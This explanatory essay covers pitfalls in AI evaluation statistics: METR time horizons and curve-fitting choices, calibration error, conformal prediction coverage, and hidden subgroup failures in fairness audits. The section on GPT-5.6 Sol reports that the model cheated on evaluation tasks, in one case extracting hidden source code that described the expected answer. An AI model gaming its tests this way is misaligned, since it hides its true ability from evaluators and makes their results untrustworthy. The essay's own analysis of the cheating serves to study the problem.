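The actual results were less smooth than the curve. Kwa and colleagues' chart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows it succeeding on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four hours. The curve predicts 41% at 85 minutes, in the middle of the first range, and 26% at 2 hours 50 minutes, in the middle of the second. Someone relying on it would have underrated the model on the shorter tasks and overrated it on the longer ones. The failures on longer tasks also help explain why the horizon was only 59 minutes even though the model succeeded on most tasks of one to two hours.

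But these ranges contained very few tasks. About 14 took between one and four hours, and about six of those took more than two. Suppose the model either can or can't do each task, and it can do 26% of tasks this long. Then about 16% of random samples of six would contain no task the model can do. So the zero is weak evidence that the curve was wrong about longer tasks, and it doesn't show that the model could never do a three-hour task.

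Even an accurate success rate for a range of lengths is an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if a company gives GPT-5 the same two-hour job every week, it is more likely to succeed or fail nearly every time than to succeed about half the time.

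In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors on what people get wrong about the measure. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours. It also does not mean an employer can hand over every task shorter than two hours, because some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

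The 80% horizon is read from a fitted curve, so it isn't a separate measurement of reliability. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, its upper and lower ends can't move independently. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve may become shallower and the model's 80% horizon may fall.

A 99% horizon would be far harder to measure. The note estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not score above 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

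### How the choice of curve changes the horizon

A second note, from March 2026, examines what happens when METR analyses the same results differently. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours and had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours.

In one test, METR replaced all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

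This happens because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for each attempt is minus the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual outcome, so a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success is penalised ten times as heavily as one where it predicted 50%. Minimising the total penalty therefore produces a shallower curve, which gives easy tasks a lower chance of success and very long tasks a higher one. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which moves the 80% point towards longer tasks and the 50% point towards shorter ones.

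The note also fits several other curves that better handle failures on easy tasks, and most of them also lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's standard curve can therefore make a model look better or worse, depending on which of the two figures a reader uses. A version that gave every model the same slope made the most accurate predictions on tasks left out of the fitting.

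The shape of the curve is only one of the choices that matter:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Usually small, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Mostly down |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller |
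| Correct for errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30%, very uncertain | Up by perhaps 20%, very uncertain |

The 40% fall for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few public research engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the fall happened just because a few tasks can move the result a lot.

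Errors in task lengths matter because the longest tasks are the hardest to time. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. When METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 were at least eight hours long, and people had timed only five of those. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, and a model that succeeds on one of those gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

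Most of these changes keep the horizon within METR's published interval, and METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Readers need to know a model's starting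 horizon to judge how large an improvement "ten times the horizon" is.

### Time horizons for other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the lengths don't transfer to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For software, competition maths and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. (On one of the screen benchmarks, its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.)

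These estimates are rougher than those for METR's own tasks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, and one score can't determine both h and β. In those cases METR set β to the average slope from its own tasks and looked for the horizon h that would reproduce the score. It warns that this can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

A time horizon makes no sense for some kinds of work. The formula assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, but models answering questions about videos do only slightly worse on long videos than on short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would drop below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes, and a time horizon that long would be an absurd measure of its ability.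 METR recommends reporting the percentage in such cases.

Even within software, length is only part of what makes a task hard. Kwa and colleagues checked each of their tasks for 16 "messy" features of real work, such as novelty or a need to coordinate in real time, and found about three in the average task. Each additional feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. None of their tasks had more than 8 of these features, but they estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

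The human times also depend on who does the work. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A model that completes a task that takes a contractor two hours may be doing work that an experienced employee could finish much faster.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A horizon can also depend on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

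| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. None of METR's tasks takes longer than about 30 hours, so both of the larger estimates are for tasks longer than any the models attempted. Estimating where success drops off requires failures on long tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting those attempts as successes removed failures that would have lowered the fitted curve.

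The three treatments measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may understate what the model could do, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

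### Does the long-run trend survive?

METR has replied to many of these criticisms that it was mainly trying to measure growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models doubled about every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. METR calls this growth rate one of the paper's most important results and says that any one model's exact horizon mattered much less.

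The slope of the trend can be right even if every horizon is wrong. If METR's task lengths are all double what they should be, every horizon will be double too, but the doubling time will be the same. Many errors affect all models alike. A sample of easy tasks, for example, raises every model's horizon. The choice of success rate has little effect on the slope for the same reason. Horizons at 80% were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, but they grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 213 days.

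An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this reply. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of seven months, that shift would move the date at which models reach any given horizon by about eight months.

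An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because newer models' horizons depend on longer tasks. If METR overestimates the length of only its longest tasks, recent progress will look faster than it was. METR acknowledges this risk and can't rule it out, because it has human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler raises the similar possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test it with the public data.

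The trend is itself a summary, and its rate depends on which years are included. METR gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days from 2023 onwards, and 89 days from 2024 onwards. These figures are partly based on revised tasks. With the older tasks, the doubling time from 2024 onwards was 109 days. The finding that horizons grew exponentially over six years is therefore better supported than any particular rate for the most recent year or two.

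*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results from METR. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

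Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly misrepresents what models can do in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models manage much shorter tasks on real work. In OpenAI's data, he says, the length of task that models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

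This is good evidence against reading METR's horizons as a guide to all office work, which METR also warns against. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because if staff gave newer models harder work, the measured horizon could grow slowly even while the models improved quickly.

### Stated confidence

A fitted curve like METR's can be right on average and wrong at particular task lengths. The method for fitting h and β guarantees that the average predicted success over all the tasks, weighted as in the fitting, equals the average observed success. So if the curve predicts too little success at some lengths, it must predict too much at others.

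The same kind of cancellation can occur when a model states how confident it is in its own answers. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives one of two levels of confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points too confident |
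| 55% | 500 | 350 | 70% | 15 points not confident enough |
| Average: 75% | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 0 |

The model's average confidence equals its accuracy, but it is overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 55%. A user who accepts only the answers marked 95% will find that one in five is wrong, when they expected one in 20. Discarding the answers marked 55% loses more correct answers than the user would expect.

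The usual way to detect this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps without regard to sign. If bin i holds nᵢ of the N answers, with accuracy aᵢ and average confidence cᵢ, then

ECE = (n₁/N)|a₁ − c₁| + … + (nₖ/N)|aₖ − cₖ|

With one bin for each level of confidence, the ECE here is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or 15 percentage points, but the result depends on how the answers are binned. The table compares this model with a perfectly calibrated one that states the same two levels of confidence, 95% and 55%, and is right that often at each level.

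| Bins | ECE of the model above | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for all answers | 0 | 0 |
| One bin for each level of confidence | 15 | 0 |
| One bin for each answer | 35.5 | 29.5 |

Splitting a bin can never lower the expected calibration error (ECE), because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin but not between bins. With a single bin, the ECE is just the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so it can miss miscalibration at particular confidence levels. With one answer per bin, accuracy in each bin can only be 0% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model can look badly calibrated.

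Accuracy in bins of intermediate size varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 55% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 55% by about 13 points on average. An evaluator who reports an ECE should therefore also report the bins and the number of answers in each.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's accuracy at different confidence levels on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was close to confidence across the range, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.7 points. After reinforcement learning, the ECE was 7.4 points.

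Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training favours calibration, since a model that is consistently too confident could reduce its training error by lowering its probabilities. But their formal argument concerns calibration at a single threshold, which is a weaker condition than a small gap in every bin.

The charts also count the model's confidence in all four options for each question. Three of those options are always wrong, and the model may correctly give many of them a probability near zero. These easy rejections can keep the ECE low even if the gaps are larger for the answers the model prefers.

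Asking a model how sure it is can give a different result from reading its internal probabilities. When OpenAI introduced the factual test SimpleQA in 2024, it asked several models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models were right more often when their stated confidence was higher, but their accuracy was well below that confidence. These models are old, and the gap may be a different size in newer ones. Calibration can also differ between groups of people, even at the same stated confidence.

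### Sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the model is.

Suppose an evaluator has 99 medical questions with known answers and four options each. The evaluator scores the right answer to each question, with a higher score for a lower model probability, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cut-off. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the first 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 scores. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is at or below the cut-off and the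 set contains the right answer.

This guarantee, called *marginal coverage*, is an average over all questions. If 5% of questions are about drug doses, the sets could miss the right answer to every one of them and still reach 90% overall, as long as they contained it for about 95% of the rest. A hospital would prefer *conditional coverage*, which means a 90% chance of containing the right answer for every kind of question.

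No method can promise useful conditional coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, and Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, prove versions of this result. The main idea is that a question can be so specific that the evaluator's data will almost certainly contain neither it nor anything very close to it. The data then can't show whether the right answer is A, B, C or D, because four worlds that differ only in the answer to this question and its closest neighbours would almost always produce the same data. The method would therefore have to behave the same way in all four.

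To be safe in all of those worlds, the method must include each option at least 90% of the time. Its set then contains at least 3.6 of the four options on average, which is nearly useless. When the answer could be any number, the average width of the set must be infinite.

The proof assumes that the method must work in every conceivable world. If we assume that similar questions have similar answers, we can use data about neighbouring questions to get narrower sets, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

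A more modest aim is to cover every slice above a certain size, without naming the slices in advance. If the overall miss rate is 0.5%, the miss rate in any slice that holds at least 5% of the cases is at most 10%. Overall coverage of 99.5% therefore ensures 90% coverage in every such slice, but it usually requires much larger prediction sets. Foygel Barber and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better than this crude approach.

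Coverage is easier to guarantee for a few slices chosen in advance. The evaluator can set one cut-off for drug doses, using only dose questions, and another for everything else. Each slice then has its own 90% guarantee, but a finer slice, such as doses for children, does not.

The evaluator needs at least nine dose questions to set such a cut-off, and many more to make it dependable. The 90% is an average over all the sets of questions the evaluator might have drawn, so the coverage of a particular cut-off may be lower. With 99 dose questions, it will typically be within about 3 points of 90%. If doses make up 5% of the available questions, the evaluator would have to sample about 2,000 questions at random to find 99 about doses.

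## What does an overall score say about particular groups of people?

An accurate overall score can hide large differences between groups of people. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that label a person as male or female from a photograph of their face. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

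Existing face collections were poorly suited to the purpose. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin type. The researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker" because a grade judged from a photograph can easily be off by one step.

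| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

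Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it mislabelled about one in five darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so the whole gap in its accuracy between skin types came from women. Grouping its results by skin type alone would suggest that it has trouble with darker skin in general, which is why it matters to combine skin type and gender.

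The overall figures also depend on the mix of faces in the test. If Microsoft's program had the same error rates for the four groups on a test with IJB-A's mix, its overall error rate would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, but it would still misclassify a fifth of darker-skinned women.

The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. All the errors by Microsoft's program there were on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it mislabelled. This subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors for them is weak evidence. The researchers conclude that image quality does not fully account for the differences. They add that skin colour itself may not be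 the cause, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test with the versions available in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The new audit added Amazon, whose program had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos, whose program had rates of 6.60% and 22.50%.

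The companies were able to fix much of the problem within months, but two companies that nobody had audited still had it. The second audit used the same 1,270 portraits as the first, so it can't show how far the improvement extends to other photographs. Both audits are too old to be evidence about programs on sale now.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the gap because they had labelled every face by sex and skin type. But sometimes the group that fares badly has no label in the data. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

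Their main example is a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random X-ray without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax, the model's AUC was 0.87, similar to published results.

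A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a visible drain in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without. The model seems to have learned partly to recognise the treatment. The overall score therefore mostly reflected performance on patients who were already receiving care, although detection matters more for untreated patients, who can die from the condition.

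Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. One is to list the important subtypes in advance and label them all. A radiologist did this for a model that detects hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of all fractures (its sensitivity) but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 cases but about seven of the roughly twelve that the model missed. This approach works only for subtypes that someone thinks of, and labelling them takes a lot of expert time.

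Reviewing the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the chest X-rays, can turn up groups that nobody expected, but the reviewer has to notice the pattern, which is hard if the group is rare. The third option is to have a program sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. This worked well on the pneumothorax cases, where 84% of the X-rays in the low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate the subtypes the model handled well from those it handled badly.

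*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. These methods usually group cases by the model's internal representation of them, but training tends to make the model discard details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a particular machine takes its pictures. If those details affect the error rate, the clusters may not reflect them. Hospital records often don't help either, because clinically important failures do not always follow the categories that developers have on file (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

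A developer who reports equal scores for every recorded group has checked only those groups. For the chest X-rays, a breakdown by age, sex and hospital would not have shown the score for patients without a drain.

### Fair by sex and by race, but not by both

A system can also pass a check on each characteristic separately and fail badly on their combination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a program that says yes to every black man and every white woman, and no to everyone else. Suppose it decides on loans for 400 applicants:

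| Loans approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Suppose a program rejects every black woman and every white man and approves everyone else, with equal numbers of applicants in all four groups. An auditor who compares men with women will find no difference in approval rates, and neither will one who compares black with white applicants. This is Robinson's point about the margins of a table, since the row and column totals would be the same if the program approved half the applicants in each group.

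The example is deliberately extreme, but Kearns and colleagues report that ordinary machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that later tests showed common techniques for making a system fair often succeed for each characteristic separately but leave substantial gaps for combinations of them.

Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes difficult. One of the datasets used by Kearns and colleagues has 18 protected attributes, and 18 yes-or-no characteristics can be combined in 262,144 ways. Kearns and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of characteristics, so the main obstacle is computation. Finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a learning problem that no known method can always solve efficiently. But standard machine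 learning tools often do well on such problems in practice, and Kearns and colleagues used them to search for badly treated groups and train fairer programs.

No program that makes mistakes can treat every conceivable group equally, because the people it misjudges are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore require equal treatment only for groups that can be defined by a fairly simple rule based on characteristics known beforehand.

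### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to predicted probabilities, starting from a weakness of ordinary calibration. Suppose that a fifth of the borrowers in a poor district have a 90% chance of repaying their loans and the rest have a 15% chance, so 30% repay overall. A bank that predicts 30% for everyone in the district is therefore perfectly calibrated there, but it will turn down reliable borrowers because of where they live.

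A predictor is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For every group S in the collection and every predicted probability v,

|v − average true chance among the members of S who received prediction v| ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. (The full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.) The groups can overlap, and there can be a huge number of them, such as every group that some combination of four characteristics picks out. If one of those combinations picks out the reliable borrowers, the bank can no longer predict 30% for them, because their average chance is 90%.

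The guarantee covers only groups that are in the collection and above a minimum size. It would not protect patients without a chest drain unless the collection included a rule that identifies them from the data on file. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that a guarantee for every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an evaluator can adjust any predictor until it is multicalibrated without making it less accurate, as measured by squared error.

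It does require more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) works out how much, using the expected calibration error of the worst group as the measure. To halve that error, a developer needs about eight times as much data in the worst case, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. Put generally, if ε is the error that the developer will accept, and we ignore logarithmic factors, the data required grows as

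1/ε² for ordinary calibration

1/ε³ for multicalibration

This is much better than the original algorithm, for which the best known guarantee grows as 1/ε⁷ on the same measure, so that halving the error takes 128 times as much data. The number of groups matters less, because the guarantee depends on its logarithm. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. (For a fixed list of groups, the data again grows as 1/ε², although the multiplier can rise steeply with each group on the list.)

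This measure of error favours large groups, however, because it weights each group by its share of the population. As with an overall failure rate, a limit of 0.01 could be met even if the error were at its maximum for a group that makes up 1% of the population. To protect such a group, the developer needs a much lower limit, and therefore far more data.

### Bias scores that cancel out

Some evaluations measure bias directly, and a score of zero can mean that there is no bias or that biases in opposite directions have cancelled out. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model questions without giving it enough information to answer them, such as which of two people was confused by a new phone. An answer that follows a stereotype scores +1, an answer that reverses the stereotype scores −1, and "can't tell", the correct answer, scores 0.

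| Stereotype tested | Follows it | Reverses it | "Can't tell" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people and technology | 30 | 10 | 60 | +0.20 |
| Women and mathematics | 10 | 30 | 60 | −0.20 |
| All questions | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0.00 |

The model tends to answer that the older person was confused by the phone and that the man, not the woman, was bad at mathematics. Its errors against older people and against men cancel out, so it gets the same overall score as a model that always answers "can't tell".

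Averaging the two scores without their signs gives 0.20, which reveals the problem. But with few questions per group, chance inflates this average, as it does the expected calibration error. The average also misses opposite answers that cancel out within a row. If the model had followed the stereotype about older people 20 times and reversed it 20 times, that row would also score zero. Reporting the share of answers other than "can't tell", here 40%, solves this second problem.

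### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Errors that fall unevenly on two groups can also ruin a comparison between them. This matters for researchers who use language models to label large collections of text, often choosing a model by its accuracy. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic and half an older drug. Three imaginary annotators read the patients' notes and recorded who had an adverse reaction.

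The first annotator gets 15% of all labels wrong at random. The second is much more accurate but misses 25% of the reactions among patients on the new drug, and only 1% among the others. The third has the opposite fault, missing 3% on the new drug and 30% on the old one. The true effect of the new drug is 1.0 on the log-odds scale. (The reaction rates in the table are approximate and follow from the settings of the simulation.)

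| | Accuracy | Reactions recorded, new drug | Reactions recorded, old drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | | 50% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses reactions to the old drug | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

Random errors make the two groups look more alike, which shrinks the estimated effect. The second annotator's errors shrink it further and make the drug look safer than it is, while the third's make it look more dangerous, even though these two accurate annotators have almost the same accuracy. Averaging their estimates would give 0.90, which is close to the truth only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

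The simulation proves that accuracy alone doesn't determine which annotator gives the best estimate, but the ranking depends on the numbers Yang and Wang chose. The third annotator's estimate is off by 0.43 and the first's by 0.38, so a slightly higher rate of random error would have made the first annotator's estimate worse than the third's.

Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with labels from eight language models. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States. The programme's estimated effect on writing about social studies was 0.44 with human graders and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the language models. The model whose grades correlated best with the human grades (0.73) gave a modest effect, while the model that gave the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65.

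This spread could also come from purely random grading errors, which favour no group of pupils. If the effects are in standard deviations, as effect sizes usually are, random errors would shrink them by different amounts for different models.

The second study is stronger evidence. It tested whether Russian state television mentions the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Human labels showed that it does, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from some of the language models showed the same pattern, but labels from two of the eight, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, showed the opposite. Random errors tend to pull a difference towards zero and would not normally reverse it, so these two models probably made different kinds of mistakes in good news and bad.

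A model's benchmark score doesn't show whether its error rate differs between groups of people. Yang and Wang found that even models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro gave different answers from one another on 16% to 38% of its questions. A researcher who wants to compare two groups should have people check a sample of labels from each to see whether the model's error rates differ.

### What a gap between groups can mean

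Groups can also differ without anything being wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a program that forecasts rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. It predicts an 80% chance of rain each day in City A and a 20% chance in City B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

If we turn the forecasts into a yes or no, the program predicts rain every day in A and never in B. It is right 80% of the time in both cities, but it wrongly predicts rain on every dry day in A and on none of the dry days in B. This difference is due to the climate and the limits of forecasting, since nobody could have known a year ahead which days in A would be dry, though the mayor of A might complain that it is unfair to her city's tourist trade.

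*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that even the best possible predictor will usually be more accurate for some groups than for others, because the groups contain different mixes of cases. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and some people's outcomes are easier to predict than others'.

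| | Clear-cut cases | Borderline cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 380 of 400 (95%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 740 (74%) |
| Group A, Model 1 | 760 of 800 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 880 (88%) |
| Group A, Model 2 | 640 of 800 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 740 (74%) |

Model 1 scores 14 points higher on Group A than on Group B, but it is equally accurate for both groups on each kind of case. If 95% and 60% are the highest accuracies possible with the available information, no change to the model would help Group B. Model 2 has equal scores for the two groups, but it is less accurate for Group A than for Group B on both kinds of case. Group B gets the same results from both models, so a developer who replaced Model 1 with Model 2 to close the gap would harm Group A without helping Group B.

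Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison alongside the usual one. The evaluator reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of cases, then compares the result with that group's actual score. For Model 1, the population reweighted to Group A's mix scores 88%, the same as Group A, so the mix explains the gap. For Model 2, the reweighted population scores 79.5% and Group A scores 74%, a difference of 5.5 points that the equal totals did not show.

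They applied the method to US census data, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, differences in personal characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between groups, and giving the model a person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions only slightly. For predicting whether a person has public health insurance, the performance differences mostly remained after adjusting for personal characteristics, and this information improved the predictions for nearly every group.

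In the income task, people with the same characteristics tend to have similar outcomes whatever their group, so a developer can learn little from a gap in accuracy about how the model treats each group. In the insurance task, people with the same characteristics have different chances of being insured depending on their group, so a model that ignores group membership will be systematically wrong about some groups.

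A mammography study illustrates why it helps to consider several characteristics together. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined race, age, breast density and the type of abnormality, which are related to one another. After allowing for this, it found no significant link between race and missed abnormalities, or between density and missed abnormalities. The model did miss more cases of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. Without the adjustment, a group in which distortion was more common could have appeared to be badly served because of its race. (As with claims of "no loss of quality", the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none.)

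The controlled comparison has a serious limitation, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Model 1 is right on only 60% of borderline cases because its developers collected too few of them, and better data would raise that to 80%. Group B would benefit most, since most of its cases are borderline. But the method would still attribute the gap to the mix of cases, because the model is equally poor on borderline cases in both groups. The mix may also have an unjust cause, such as worse medical care that has left one group with more complicated illnesses.

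Neither kind of comparison can detect a fault in the data. Suppose a disease affects 20% of people in each of two groups, and doctors diagnose every case in the first group but only half the cases in the second. A model that perfectly reproduces the medical records will score 100% for both groups, and a controlled comparison will find no difference between them, but the model will miss half of the sick people in the second group. To discover this, someone has to know how the records were made or test a sample of people independently of them.

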